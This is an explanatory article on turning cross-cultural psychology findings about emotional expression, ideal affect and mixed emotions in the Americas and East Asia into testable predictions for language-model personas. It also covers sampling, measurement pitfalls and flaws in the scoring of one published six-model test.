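# Using human cross-cultural emotion findings as hypotheses for testing language model outputs

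## How emotional expression differs across cultures, and why models are tested on it

Cross-cultural research on emotion compares what people in different societies feel, what they show of it, and what they think they ought to feel or show. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s, often by giving people in two or more countries the same questionnaire, film or diary and comparing their responses. Since 2023 some researchers have used the results to make predictions about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from large collections of text to continue the text a user supplies. If Americans report more pride than Japanese people do, a model that has learned from both countries' writing might reproduce the difference when it answers as an American and then as a Japanese person. Testing this requires knowing exactly what the psychologists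 measured.

### Feeling, showing, approving and wanting

Suppose a woman wins a promotion that a close colleague also wanted. She feels proud, and psychologists call this feeling her actual affect. At lunch she gives a small smile and changes the subject, which is her emotional expression, the part other people can see or hear. She believes that nobody should gloat in front of a disappointed friend. This is a display rule, a norm about which emotions to show, to whom and when. If asked how she would like to feel in general, she might answer "calm" rather than "thrilled", and that preference is her ideal affect. People in two countries may differ on one of these and agree on the rest, so a finding about one is poor evidence about another.

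Display rules became a standard explanation after a 1972 experiment by Wallace Friesen, described in *A Half-Century Assessment of the Study of Culture and Emotion* (Matsumoto and Wilson, 2022). Friesen recorded the faces of American and Japanese participants as they watched distressing films of body mutilation and sinus surgery. Both groups showed disgust, fear, sadness and anger in similar ways when they watched alone, but their expressions were less alike when an experimenter was in the room. Psychologists attributed the change to rules about what people may show in company, but did not map such display rules across a wide range of countries until the 2000s.

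*Mapping expressive differences around the world* (Matsumoto, Yoo and colleagues, 2008) is the main survey of display rules, the norms for what a person should do with a given emotion in a given situation. More than 5,000 respondents in 32 countries completed its questionnaire. In every country, people endorsed more expression toward members of their own group than toward outsiders. Individualistic and collectivistic countries differed in how much expression people endorsed overall, and in the norms for particular emotions toward insiders and outsiders. In an earlier study by Matsumoto, summarized in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Cultural Display Rules*, Americans thought negative emotions more acceptable in close relationships, whereas Japanese participants thought them more appropriate toward outsiders or people of lower status. Comparisons of how acceptable anger is in different countries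 should therefore specify whom the anger is directed at.

The 2008 survey also measured rules rather than behavior, as Yeung, Lun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Societal Progress Muting the Expressivity of Negative Emotions?*. They measured how often people express an emotion relative to how often they feel it. In a sample of 12,549 people from 48 nations, and again in an extended sample of 19,690 people from 65 nations, people tended to express negative emotions less often than they felt them. Social trust, the quality and fairness of institutions, and human development all predicted the size of that gap, but individualism did not. These results give little support to the assumption that people in collectivistic countries hide more of what they feel.

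Research on ideal affect, the feelings people aim for, grew out of studies that found few cultural differences in emotional responses. In her early work, Jeanne Tsai, a psychologist now at Stanford, compared European Americans with Asian Americans as they watched sad or funny films, relived emotional episodes, or discussed conflicts with their romantic partners. Tsai (2024) recalls in *Investigating Culture and Emotion* that the groups hardly differed in heart rate or skin conductance. They differed little in the feelings they reported and not at all in how much negative emotion they showed, although European Americans smiled more. These results led her to ask whether culture influences the feelings people aim for more than the feelings they have.

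In two studies reported in *Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*, Tsai, Knutson and Fung (2006) asked participants to rate how much they felt various states on average and how much they would ideally like to feel them, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "an extreme amount". The first study compared European American and East Asian American students, and the second compared European Americans, Chinese Americans and students in Hong Kong. After controlling for actual feelings, the researchers found that both American groups valued excitement and similar high-energy states more than the Hong Kong students did, while the Hong Kong and Asian American students valued calm more than European Americans did. All the groups wanted to feel good more than bad.

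Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*, pooled 124 datasets from two decades of research, covering more than 31,000 people. The difference in how much cultures value excitement has lasted, but the difference for calm is less consistent, partly because European Americans have come to value calm more. Some studies now find no gap for calm, or even the reverse.

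Tsai and her students coded 2,610 facial expressions in best-selling children's storybooks and found wider, toothier smiles in the American books than in the Taiwanese ones. Language models learn from books, magazines and websites, so their training data may contain far more examples of the feelings that people in a country admire than of the feelings those people have day to day.

### Independent and interdependent selves

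The usual explanation for these differences starts with how people think of themselves. In the independent view, a person consists of internal attributes such as traits, goals and attitudes, and acts on them. Kitayama and Salvador (2024), in *Cultural Psychology*, describe this view as prevalent in Western societies. In the interdependent view, roles and relationships define a person, who adjusts to what others expect. For example, a student with the independent view might choose accounting because she is good with numbers, while a student with the interdependent view might choose it because her family's shop will need a bookkeeper.

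Most of the evidence comes from comparing North Americans with East Asians. In *Varieties of Interdependence and the Emergence of the Modern West*, Kitayama, Salvador and colleagues argue that interdependence does not always involve reserve. In their account, East Asians maintain interdependence largely by avoiding conflict, while people in Arab regions assert themselves to protect their group, South Asians argue conflicts out, and Latin Americans openly express emotions that create a shared mood. Researchers therefore cannot simply use the prediction for Japan to test a model's Chilean answers.

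The two views of the self correspond to two families of emotion. Engaging emotions, such as warmth toward teammates after a win or guilt at having let them down, tie a person to others. Disengaging emotions, such as pride in one's own goal or anger at the referee, assert the self as separate from others. Both families include pleasant and unpleasant emotions, which gives four groups.

| | Engaging | Disengaging |
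|---|---|---|
| Positive | friendly feelings, respect, sympathy | pride, superiority, self-esteem |
| Negative | guilt, shame, indebtedness, fear of causing trouble for someone | anger, frustration, sulkiness |

These groups come from a comparison of Japan and the United States by Kitayama, Mesquita and Karasawa (2006), a common starting point for later work. They predicted that Japanese culture encourages engaging emotions and North American culture disengaging ones, and ran two studies that measured both kinds repeatedly across social situations. In the diary study, as described in Penn State's textbook chapter *Subjective Feelings*, Japanese and American participants recalled the most emotional episode of each day for 14 days and rated how strongly they had felt 27 emotions during it. Overall, Japanese participants reported engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, and Americans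 showed the reverse. General good feeling was more closely associated with positive engaging emotions in Japan, and tended to go with disengaging ones in the United States.

The diary study supports the prediction that Americans will report more disengaging emotions, such as pride and anger, than Japanese people. It gives much weaker grounds for predicting that Japanese people will report more engaging emotions, such as guilt and friendliness, than Americans. For positive emotions, the American averages rose from about 3 on a five-point scale for engaging emotions to above 3.5 for disengaging ones, while the Japanese averages fell from about 2.75 to below 2.5. For negative emotions, both groups rated the disengaging kind higher, but the gap was larger for Americans (roughly 2.5 to 3.5, against 2.6 to 2.8). In Penn State's direct comparison of the countries, Americans are higher on disengaging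 emotions and there is no difference on engaging ones. All of these ratings measure emotion that people remembered feeling, not how much they showed.

Mixed emotions are positive and negative emotions that a person feels in the same situation. For example, someone who does well on an exam may be delighted with the grade and uneasy because a friend failed. Stanford News (2015), which gives this example, reports that a number of studies have found East Asians more likely than European Americans to feel both during good events. Kitayama and Salvador report that when researchers asked people to list the features of happiness, Americans named mostly pleasant ones, whereas Japanese participants also mentioned that happiness invites envy and does not last. Miyamoto and Ryff (2011), in *Cultural differences in the dialectical and non-dialectical emotional styles*, found Japanese people more likely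 than Americans to feel both positive and negative emotions moderately often, but no more likely to feel both frequently.

A chatbot responds in words, so the closest human parallel may be the emotions people mention when answering questions. Uchida, Townsend and colleagues (2009), in *Emotions as Within or Between People?*, analyzed 121 questions and answers from television interviews with successful athletes at the 2004 Olympics. Japanese and American athletes were equally likely to mention an emotion when asked directly about their feelings, but Japanese athletes were much more likely to mention one when asked about other people. When asked the same question about family support, one Japanese athlete described being really happy to meet the family's expectations, while an American said only that the family had always been supportive. The sample is small, at eleven interviews, but it suggests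 that a cultural difference can appear or disappear depending on how a question is worded.

### What a model does with a question

A prompt is the text that a user or researcher gives a model. It may contain a situation, a question, a rating scale and instructions for formatting the answer. A persona is an instruction in the prompt to answer as a given kind of person, such as a citizen of Chile. It changes the text that the model continues, and so which continuations are likely, but it doesn't change the model itself.

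A model that receives the same prompt twice may well produce two different answers, because it builds an answer one word (or fragment of a word) at a time and usually picks each one partly by chance. At every step it computes a score for each candidate and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice is, enters at this point. If candidate *i* has score s(i) and the temperature is T, its probability is

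p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all candidates *j*. Say the model has to give a rating, and the only serious candidates are "4", "3" and "5", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 it will produce "4" about 67% of the time, "3" about 24% and "5" about 9%. Lower the temperature to 0.5 and the share of "4" rises to 87%; raise it to 2 and the share falls to 51%. Researchers therefore put the same question many times and look at the whole response distribution, meaning how often each point of the scale comes up. A hundred answers from a Japanese persona are still a hundred draws from one model, and their spread depends on a setting the researcher chose. They are not a sample of a hundred Japanese people.

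### Why researchers run these tests

People in many countries now turn to chatbots for advice and comfort. If a student in Seoul writes that she has failed an exam and shamed her parents, a reply that treats her shame as a simple lack of self-confidence could miss what troubles her. So could a reply that assumes, from her nationality alone, that she cares only about her parents' opinion. Testing models against human findings can help detect whether they apply one emotional pattern to everyone or stereotype people by nationality.

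Some researchers also use models in place of human participants, to try out a questionnaire or to estimate how people they cannot easily reach would respond. A model used this way has to reproduce both the average responses and the variation around them, or its errors will carry over into the research. This is a stricter requirement than for a model that gives advice, which does not need to imitate the average Korean, and probably should not, since no user is exactly average.

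A simple test could use this situation: your team has won a local football match and you scored the deciding goal. One prompt tells the model to answer as a citizen of the United States and another as a citizen of Japan, with every other word the same. Both ask how proud the person feels, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), and the researcher sends each prompt 100 times. Based on the diary study by Kitayama and colleagues, the researcher would predict a higher average for the American persona. Averages of, say, 4.4 for the American persona and 3.6 for the Japanese one would count as directional agreement, meaning the model's groups differ in the same direction as the human groups, whatever the size of the difference. Equal averages, or a higher one for the Japanese persona, would count against the prediction. The researcher could also ask how friendly the person feels toward the teammates,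 where the diary study found no difference between the countries, to check whether the American persona gives higher ratings to everything.

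## Choosing a human finding and checking how firm it is

Suppose a small study wrongly concludes that Chileans show less pride than Peruvians. A test based on that study will fail a model that describes both countries accurately and pass one that repeats the mistake. Before writing any prompts, a researcher needs to know how the psychologists got their result and whether anyone else has found the same thing. Two human studies supplied the predictions for the most direct tests of language models. One compares how strongly people in the Americas and Japan express engaging and disengaging emotions, and the other compares mixed emotions in Japan and the United States.

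### Expressing closeness, pride, guilt and anger

Salvador, Idrovo Carlier and colleagues (2024), in *Emotionally expressive interdependence in Latin America*, tested whether Latin Americans maintain interdependence by openly expressing warm feelings. Their first study had 598 adults (198 in the United States, 197 in Mexico and 203 in Chile), all citizens of the country where they were born and still lived. The Americans also had to be white and of non-Hispanic ancestry, so the results do not describe Americans in general.

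In *Expressing Social Emotions*, Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) describe the questionnaire, which they later gave to six language models. Participants imagined discussing four events with friends and family: doing well on an exam or assignment, doing poorly on an important one, hearing about something good that had happened to friends or family, and hearing about something bad. For each event, they rated how strongly they would express 12 emotions, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very strongly). "Expressing" meant using gestures or facial expressions to show a feeling. Eight of the emotions were engaging or disengaging: closeness, friendly feelings, pride, self-esteem, guilt, shame, anger and frustration. The other four (calm, happy, elated and unhappy) were neither.

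Latin Americans gave higher ratings than Americans to both engaging and disengaging emotions. Overall, Latin Americans rated engaging emotions higher than disengaging ones, and Americans did the reverse. How the two kinds compared also depended on the event and on whether the emotion was pleasant. The result is easy to misquote as "Latin Americans express engaging emotions and Americans express disengaging ones."

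| Event | Pleasant emotions: closeness and friendliness against pride and self-esteem | Unpleasant emotions: guilt and shame against anger and frustration |
|---|---|---|
| Own success | Pride and self-esteem higher in both groups, by more among Americans | Almost no difference |
| Own failure | Closeness and friendliness higher in both groups, by more among Latin Americans | Anger and frustration higher in both groups, by more among Americans |
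| Good news about friends or family | Closeness and friendliness higher in both groups, by more among Latin Americans | Almost no difference |
| Bad news about friends or family | Closeness and friendliness higher in both groups, by more among Latin Americans | Anger and frustration higher in both groups, with the clearest American lead |

Americans therefore put pride ahead of closeness only after a success of their own, and Latin Americans did the same by a smaller margin. A researcher who took "Americans favor pride" from a summary and applied it to all four events would test the model against a pattern the participants did not show. Summaries can also contain errors. One table in the paper by Bhattacharyya and colleagues lists anger as engaging and guilt as disengaging, although its appendix classifies them correctly. Anyone who copied the table would reverse the prediction for both emotions.

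The second study gave the same questionnaire to about 550 people in Colombia, the United States and Japan, according to the University of Michigan's *Emotional expression is about fostering connections, not asserting individuality* (2023). The contrast between Latin Americans and Americans appeared again. Japanese participants expressed positive emotions less than either of the other groups, but tended more strongly to express guilt and shame. Kitayama, Salvador and colleagues add that Latin Americans were the most expressive overall and the Japanese the least. Both groups favored engaging emotions, mainly pleasant ones such as closeness for Latin Americans and mainly unpleasant ones such as guilt for the Japanese.

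Psychologists disagree about why Latin Americans express so much emotion. Science News' *Latin America defies cultural theories based on East-West comparisons* describes research in which people rated how well statements such as "I consider my happiness separate from the happiness of my friends and family" reflected their values. Latin Americans were at least as independent as Westerners on six of seven dimensions, and later analyses of 17,255 people in 53 nations produced largely similar results. Kitayama and colleagues reply that showing emotion can serve relationships as well as the self, and they cite Latin Americans' preference for engaging emotions as evidence. A test of a model can use the ratings as its source finding without settling this disagreement, but then a match cannot count as support for either side.

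*Sino-India difference in collectivism and its association with cultural heritage concerning argumentation* gives an idea of how large such differences can be. It compares how much more people experience engaging emotions than disengaging ones. On average, this difference was 1.38 points in China, 0.63 in the United States and 0.19 in India. The gap between China and the United States is d = 0.69, where d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individuals within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen American will still lean more toward engaging emotions than a randomly chosen Chinese person about 31% of the time.

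The American average in that study was above zero, meaning that the Americans leaned toward engaging emotions. In the Salvador study and in the diary study by Kitayama, Mesquita and Karasawa, they leaned toward disengaging ones. The questions differed, and the comparison with China and India measured what people felt, whereas Salvador and colleagues asked what people would show. The discrepancy suggests that the sign of the American average depends partly on which emotions and events the researcher asks about. India's average was also below the American one (d = 0.46), the opposite of what a simple division into collectivistic and individualistic countries would predict.

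### Mixed emotions after success and failure

Earlier studies had found that positive and negative emotions are less opposed in East Asia than in North America, but they mostly relied on correlations, which do not show whether someone felt both in the same situation. In *Culture and mixed emotions*, Miyamoto, Uchida and Ellsworth (2010) instead asked Japanese and American respondents to describe situations in which they had felt mixed emotions. The two groups described mostly similar situations, which the researchers then presented to new respondents in both countries.

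Japanese participants reported more mixed emotions than Americans in the mainly pleasant situations, but the two groups did not differ in the mainly unpleasant situations or in those that mixed good and bad. Collecting situations from both countries was sensible, because a list written only by Americans might have included events that mean little, or something different, in Japan.

In a second study, students recalled a success, a failure and a move to a new environment from their own lives. As in the first study, Japanese students remembered more mixed emotions after the success, but the groups did not differ after the failure or the move. The finding that Dudy and colleagues (2024) later applied to language models is therefore quite narrow. It does not imply that a Japanese persona should give more mixed answers to everything.

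Differences in "self-agency," or how much people thought they had caused the event themselves, statistically accounted for the cultural difference in the pleasant situations. A researcher who rewords a situation may therefore change the size of the human difference, or remove it. For example, "You passed the exam after studying for months" emphasizes the person's own part in the success more than "your teacher's help got you through the exam" does.

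Leu, Mesquita and colleagues (2010) used a different method in *Situational differences in dialectical emotions*. They gave 47 European American, 40 Chinese and 121 Japanese students standardized stories and asked what the main character would feel. The cultural difference in opposing emotions again appeared only in positive situations. East Asian students also named more feelings that were neither pleasant nor unpleasant, especially in the mixed stories. A scoring system with only positive and negative categories would miss those answers.

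A finding of "no difference" is harder to rely on than a finding of a difference. With 47 people in one group and 40 in the other, a simple comparison of averages has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about d = 0.6 or larger. Combining the Chinese and Japanese students lowers that threshold to a little under 0.5, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference after failure. With groups of about 200, as in Salvador's first study, the same comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.28.

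One common explanation for why the difference is limited to pleasant events is dialecticism, a tolerance of contradiction and change that researchers associate with Buddhism and other Asian traditions. *Wanting to Maximize the Positive and Minimize the Negative* (Sims, Tsai and colleagues, 2015) argues that ideal affect, meaning the feelings people want to have, also matters. If Americans more strongly want to feel good and not bad, they have more reason to keep unpleasant feelings out of a happy moment. Two studies in the United States and China, in which people repeatedly reported their feelings over time, supported this. A third study showed that ideal affect was distinct from a dialectical view of oneself.

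Their fourth study was an experiment, which gives better evidence about cause. The researchers changed how much participants in the United States and Hong Kong wanted to maximize positive feelings and minimize negative ones, then showed them television clips. Changing this motivation affected how mixed their emotions were during a pleasant clip, but not during an unpleasant clip or one that combined the two. Miyamoto and Leu had also found a cultural difference in pleasant situations.

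But Sims and colleagues meant something different by "mixed." They measured the correlation between a person's positive and negative feelings over many moments. In an earlier Canadian study that they cite, this correlation averaged −.25 for students of European descent and −.12 for those of East Asian descent. A weaker negative correlation means bad feelings are less likely to fall when good feelings rise. It does not show that the student was delighted and worried about the same exam. Sims and colleagues' work supports Miyamoto's finding and helps explain it, but does not directly replicate it.

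Some evidence comes from web text rather than questionnaires. According to Government Executive (2016), Grossmann, Huynh and Ellsworth searched 1.3 million English-language web pages from 10 countries for positive emotion words within two words of a negative one. Such pairs were more common on pages from Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore than on pages from six mainly Western countries, including the United States and Britain. South Africa fell in between. The search involved no rating scales, so the difference cannot come from how people use them. But word pairs are a crude measure, since "happy, not sad" would count as mixed emotion.

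Ellsworth is an author of the Miyamoto, Leu and web-page studies, so they are less independent than studies by three separate teams would be. Mixed emotions also occur outside East Asia. *Compassion in Mexico and the United States* describes Indigenous South American groups who sing and dance with joy while crying at the burials of young children. A researcher would have no good human evidence for using a Mexican persona as the "unmixed" comparison for a Japanese one.

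### Who took part, and when

The Americans in Salvador's first study averaged 37.4 years of age, the Mexicans 26.5 and the Chileans 24.5. If people become more or less expressive with age, some of the national difference could be due to age. The researchers checked for effects of age, the region where people grew up and socioeconomic status, and found no systematic effects. This is only partly reassuring, because the Chilean ages had a standard deviation of 5 years, so even a Chilean two standard deviations above the average was younger than the average American. The study had too few older Chileans to show how Chileans in their late thirties express emotions, and a statistical adjustment can't make up for that lack of data.

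Student samples avoid the age gap, but students in Tokyo and Michigan may be more like each other than like their own grandparents, and an exam matters more to them than to a farmer or a retired nurse. Sims and colleagues point out that most findings on mixed emotions came from college students, but in their own work the difference between Chinese and American participants also appeared among adults from the wider community. Online samples include more kinds of people but still leave out those who are rarely online or have no interest in paid surveys.

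No sample of 200 can represent all the variation inside a country. Bhattacharyya and colleagues list class, region, indigeneity, generation and migration among the influences on emotional expression in the countries they studied. Senft, Doucerain and colleagues (2023) examined variation within cultural contexts as well as between them. A national average describes a group, so in a test of a model, a single Chilean persona who would show a lot of pride is believable, even if the average over many Chilean personas should lean toward closeness.

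Old data can mislead too, because a cultural gap can fade within two decades, as Tsai, Chen and colleagues found for the value placed on calm. Miyamoto's result may have lasted better, but nobody can tell from the 2010 data alone. If a model trained on recent text fails to reproduce it, the reason may be that the human difference has shrunk.

### What people do with a rating scale

Both source studies relied on people's descriptions of their own emotions, with no observation of their behavior. Salvador's participants rated how strongly they *would* express a feeling in an imagined conversation. They may have misjudged this or reported what they thought proper. This is a smaller problem when the model also answers a questionnaire, because the two sets of answers are at least of the same kind. It becomes serious if a researcher uses the ratings to predict how a chatbot should write in an ordinary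 conversation.

People also have response styles, habits in using a scale that have little to do with the question. Some choose high numbers for everything, and others avoid the ends of the scale. If x is how strongly someone would express an emotion, the rating r given by a member of group g can be written roughly as

r = a(g) + b(g) · x,

where a(g) moves all of the group's ratings up or down and b(g), a positive number, stretches or squeezes them. If Latin Americans have a higher a(g), they will appear more expressive than Americans even when the two groups behave identically. This is a good reason to be careful with the finding that Latin Americans are more expressive overall.

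The balance between engaging and disengaging emotions is safer. Subtracting one rating from the other removes a(g):

r(engaging) − r(disengaging) = b(g) · [x(engaging) − x(disengaging)].

Changing b(g) can widen or narrow the gap, but it cannot turn a lean toward closeness into a lean toward pride. A response style of this simple kind therefore cannot explain why the Latin Americans and the Americans lean in opposite directions.

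For mixed emotions, the main worry is that participants avoid the ends of the scale. Someone who feels very happy and not at all guilty might answer 5 and 2 instead of 6 and 1, and so appear to have mixed feelings. If Japanese participants did this more than Americans, they would seem more mixed both in pleasant situations and after failures. Neither Miyamoto nor Leu found that they seemed more mixed after failures. In the Canadian study of correlations, response style did not explain the cultural difference either.

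The reference-group effect is harder to remove. Steven Heine and colleagues gave this name in 2002 to people's habit of rating themselves against others in their own society. A woman in Guadalajara who laughs and hugs more than almost anyone in Osaka might call herself moderately expressive, because her sisters are louder. Suppose people subtract a share w of their country's average, m(g), before choosing a number. The country's average rating then becomes

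c + k · (1 − w) · m(g),

where c and k describe how everyone uses the scale. If two countries truly differ by one point, k is 1 and w is one half, the questionnaire will show a difference of half a point. If w is 1, it will show none. Equal averages in two countries may therefore hide a real difference, and a difference that does appear may be too small. Questions about concrete behavior, such as whether you would phone your parents the same day, reduce the problem because they leave less room for comparison with the neighbors.

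Finally, the question has to mean the same thing to everyone, which psychologists call measurement equivalence. The Spanish word *vergüenza*, which the questionnaire uses for shame, can also mean embarrassment. If it draws higher ratings for that reason, a(g) is higher for this word alone, and subtracting other ratings will not remove the error. A researcher needs b(g) to be equal for each question to compare how emotions relate to one another in two countries, and needs a(g) to be equal too to compare averages. The usual check is to fit one statistical model to both groups, force these values to be the same, and see whether the fit gets much worse.

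Each of Salvador's categories contains only two emotions, which limits what such a check can show. The researchers did calculate Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers within a category go together. High alphas in both Mexico and the United States would show that each group answered consistently, but the categories could still be measuring different things in the two groups.

The list of emotions a study asks about can affect its result as much as the translation. *Cultural Differences in Emotion Suppression in Belgian and Japanese Couples* points out that most cross-cultural studies of suppression asked about disengaging emotions. One such study included anger, contempt and disgust but left out shame, worry and guilt, and found that more individualistic people expressed their emotions more. That finding may apply only to anger and similar emotions, so it would be a poor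 basis for predicting that a model should portray Japanese people as hiding their guilt.

### Criteria for a usable finding

A human result is a reasonable basis for a test if it meets most of these conditions:

- It names the groups, the emotions and the kind of situation, and makes clear whether people reported what they felt, showed or approved of.
- A second sample has shown a difference in the same direction, preferably with a different team or method.
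- The samples were large enough to estimate the size of the difference, and the groups were similar in age and background or the researchers examined the effect of those differences.
- The difference cannot easily come from response styles, comparison with compatriots or a word that changes meaning in translation.
- The data are recent, or someone has repeated the study recently.

The contrast Salvador found in the balance of engaging and disengaging emotions does well on most of these checks, though the same team ran both studies with the same questionnaire. The claim about overall expressiveness is weaker because of response styles. The difference Miyamoto found in pleasant situations has good support from other methods, but the data are old. The equal results after failure are better treated as an open question than as a prediction that the model's two personas must be equal.

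Results close to the threshold of statistical significance need separate treatment because they may not replicate. If a comparison between countries gives p = 0.07, a gap at least that large would appear in 7% of such studies even if the countries did not differ. If the true difference equals the observed one, a repeat study with the same number of people would reach p < 0.05 only about 44% of the time. That figure is about 38% for an original result of p = 0.1 and about 91% for p = 0.001.

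Making more comparisons also raises the chance of finding a false difference. A mixed-emotion survey can compare two countries on many emotions and situations. If a researcher makes ten independent comparisons and accepts any p-value below 0.1, there is a 65% chance of at least one false difference when no real ones exist. If a test gives the model one point for matching each human result, regardless of how strong the result is, the score will therefore partly reflect chance. If a researcher includes a marginal result from Miyamoto's survey at all, they should report it separately from the firm ones, because a model whose output contradicts a result at p = 0.07 may well be describing Japan correctly.

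## Turning a finding into predictions a model can fail

"Latin Americans use emotion to connect with others" is a fair summary of Salvador's study, but it is too vague to test a model. A sympathetic reader could claim a match even if the model rated closeness highly for every persona, or rated pride highly only after an exam. A researcher therefore needs to decide, before sending any prompts, which numbers to compare and which outcomes would count as failure. Bhattacharyya and colleagues did much of this when they turned Salvador's results into predictions about six language models.

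### From a result to a prediction

| Step | What the researcher decides | Choice in the six-model test |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Whether the prediction concerns feeling, showing, approving or wanting | Showing a feeling through gestures or facial expressions |
| Groups | Whom each persona represents | White citizens of the United States, citizens of Mexico and citizens of Chile, all born and living there |
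| Situations | Which events the model responds to | A good or bad event that happens to oneself or to friends and family |
| Measure | What the model produces and how to combine it | A rating from 1 to 6 for each emotion, grouped by type of emotion |
| Direction | Which rating should be higher | Eight comparisons, labeled H1a to H5 |
| Size | How large the difference should be | No minimum |
| Failure | Which results count against the prediction | A significant difference in the wrong direction scores −1, and no significant difference scores 0 |

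The predictions treat Mexicans and Chileans as one Latin American group, so a model could describe Mexicans well and Chileans badly and still pass. A researcher who is interested in Chile should make a separate prediction for it.

A prediction that doesn't specify the size of a gap is easier to pass with a model than with people, because a model may give nearly the same rating every time. Suppose its ratings for each persona have a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. With 190 answers per persona, the number that Bhattacharyya and colleagues collected for each prompt, a gap of about 0.04 points on the six-point scale would be statistically significant. If the human gap was half a point, the model could pass with a gap less than a tenth as large. A stricter prediction might require the model's gap to be between half and twice the human gap. The upper limit would rule out models that stereotype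 by exaggerating a real difference.

### Simulating a group, knowing about it and leaning toward it

A researcher also has to decide which claim about the model to test. One claim is that the model can *simulate* members of a group. To test this, the researcher tells it to answer, for example, as a citizen of Chile and compares its ratings with those of Chileans. All eight predictions by Bhattacharyya and colleagues are of this kind.

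Another claim is that the model can accurately describe how people in a group usually behave. To test this, the researcher asks about the group directly, without setting a persona, for example whether a Chilean or a white American would express guilt more strongly after failing a test. Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked such questions in a follow-up experiment, and all six models gave a different result for which group is more expressive overall than they had in their persona ratings.

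Language may explain part of the change, since the Latin American personas had answered in Spanish and the follow-up questions were in English. But for three models (Phi 4, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3), the two methods gave opposite results even when the personas also answered in English. Mistral and Qwen rated the Latin American personas as more expressive, as in the human data, but usually chose the American when asked directly. Phi did the reverse, though it chose the Latin American only 54% of the time. Success at simulation is therefore weak evidence of knowledge, and vice versa.

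Small changes in wording can also change which construct a prompt measures. In another follow-up, the prompt told the model to think about which of two emotions it would express "more strongly and appropriately." Salvador's participants had rated only how strongly they would express each emotion, so "appropriately" added a question about display rules.

A third kind of claim is that a model's default answers lean toward one culture. To test this, the researcher prompts the model without naming a nationality and checks whether its ratings are closer to those of, for example, Americans than to those of Mexicans or Chileans. The eight predictions cannot test this claim because their prompts all name a nationality. A model might have a strongly American default and still imitate a Chilean well when asked. It might also imitate every nationality badly without its errors resembling the answers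 of people from any particular country.

### The eight predictions

The last column of this table shows whether a model could pass each prediction by ignoring the persona and giving every nationality the same ratings.

| Label | Prediction | Could a model that ignores the persona pass? |
|---|---|---|
| H1a | Latin Americans express engaging emotions more than disengaging ones | Yes, but not H1b as well |
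| H1b | European Americans express disengaging emotions more than engaging ones | Yes, but not H1a as well |
| H2a | Among positive emotions, both groups express engaging ones more | Yes |
| H2b | The gap in H2a is larger for Latin Americans | No |
| H3a | Among negative emotions, both groups express disengaging ones more | Yes |
| H3b | The gap in H3a is larger for European Americans | No |
| H4 | Latin Americans are more expressive overall | No |
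| H5 | Both groups express positive emotions more than negative ones | Yes |

The paper refers to nine hypotheses and a scoring range of −9 to +9, but it lists only these eight, so the range should be −8 to +8.

A model that ignored the persona could pass H2a, H3a, H5 and either H1a or H1b. It would fail the other half of H1 and score zero on the three remaining predictions, for a total of 3. Four of the six real models scored lower in the main experiment, so the total score is a poor measure of whether a model distinguishes between cultures. H2b, H3b, H4, and H1a and H1b together are more informative, because a model can pass them only if its answers change with the persona.

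### What an overall comparison hides

Together, H1b and H2a imply that the European American lead for disengaging emotions comes entirely from negative emotions, even though H1b sounds like a statement about pride. The invented ratings below satisfy all eight predictions.

| Invented average rating | European Americans | Latin Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, friendliness (positive engaging) | 4.2 | 4.8 |
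| Pride, self-esteem (positive disengaging) | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Guilt, shame (negative engaging) | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Anger, frustration (negative disengaging) | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| All engaging emotions | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| All disengaging emotions | 3.3 | 3.45 |

The European Americans in this table express closeness and friendliness 0.2 points more than pride and self-esteem, but they express anger and frustration 0.6 points more than guilt and shame. The second gap is larger, so they express disengaging emotions more than engaging ones overall. They still express disengaging emotions less than the Latin Americans do, as in Salvador's data.

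The same reasoning works for any set of averages. For group g, let P(g) be the lead of engaging over disengaging emotions among positive emotions, and let N(g) be the lead of disengaging over engaging emotions among negative ones. Each type contains two emotions, so the overall lead of engaging emotions is

[P(g) − N(g)] / 2.

H1b requires this to be negative for European Americans, so N must be larger than P. H2a requires P to be positive, so N must also be positive, and it accounts for all of the disengaging lead. For Latin Americans, by contrast, H1a and H3a together imply that the preference for engaging emotions comes entirely from the positive ones.

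Bhattacharyya and colleagues introduce this contrast with pride as an example of what European Americans express more and guilt as an example of what Latin Americans express more. Both are correct examples of their categories, but the result comes from anger and frustration for European Americans and from closeness and friendliness for Latin Americans.

The predictions also overlap. If H1a and H1b are both true of the averages, then

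[P(Latin) − P(European)] + [N(European) − N(Latin)] > 0,

so at least one of the two brackets must be positive. The first bracket is H2b and the second is H3b. A model that passes both halves of H1 will therefore pass at least one of these as well, and counting them as separate successes overstates the evidence. (Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared whole distributions by rank, so for their tests these relationships hold only approximately.)

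Averaging over events hides even more, so the next table splits the same invented data by event. Each number is the engaging rating minus the disengaging one, so a negative number means disengaging emotions are rated higher. The signs and the differences between the groups follow the pattern in Salvador's data.

| Event | Positive emotions, European Americans | Positive emotions, Latin Americans | Negative emotions, European Americans | Negative emotions, Latin Americans |
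|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own success | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Own failure | +0.3 | +0.6 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| Good news about others | +0.7 | +1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad news about others | +0.4 | +1.0 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Average | +0.2 | +0.6 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

A model could reproduce this table exactly, except that its European American persona expresses more closeness than pride after its own success (+0.6 instead of −0.6). The persona's average for positive emotions would rise from +0.2 to +0.5, still below the Latin American +0.6, and disengaging emotions would still exceed engaging ones overall, by 0.05 points. If closeness rose by as much as pride fell, the averages would still satisfy all eight predictions, even though the model reversed the result for the one event in which European Americans expressed more pride than closeness.

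Hardly anyone expresses shame or anger about passing an exam, so both ratings are near the bottom of the scale and their difference is close to zero, as the table shows. In this example, including the two good events halves the European American gap for negative emotions from 1.2 to 0.6. A model could also match the human result for those events just by giving negative emotions low ratings when the news is good.

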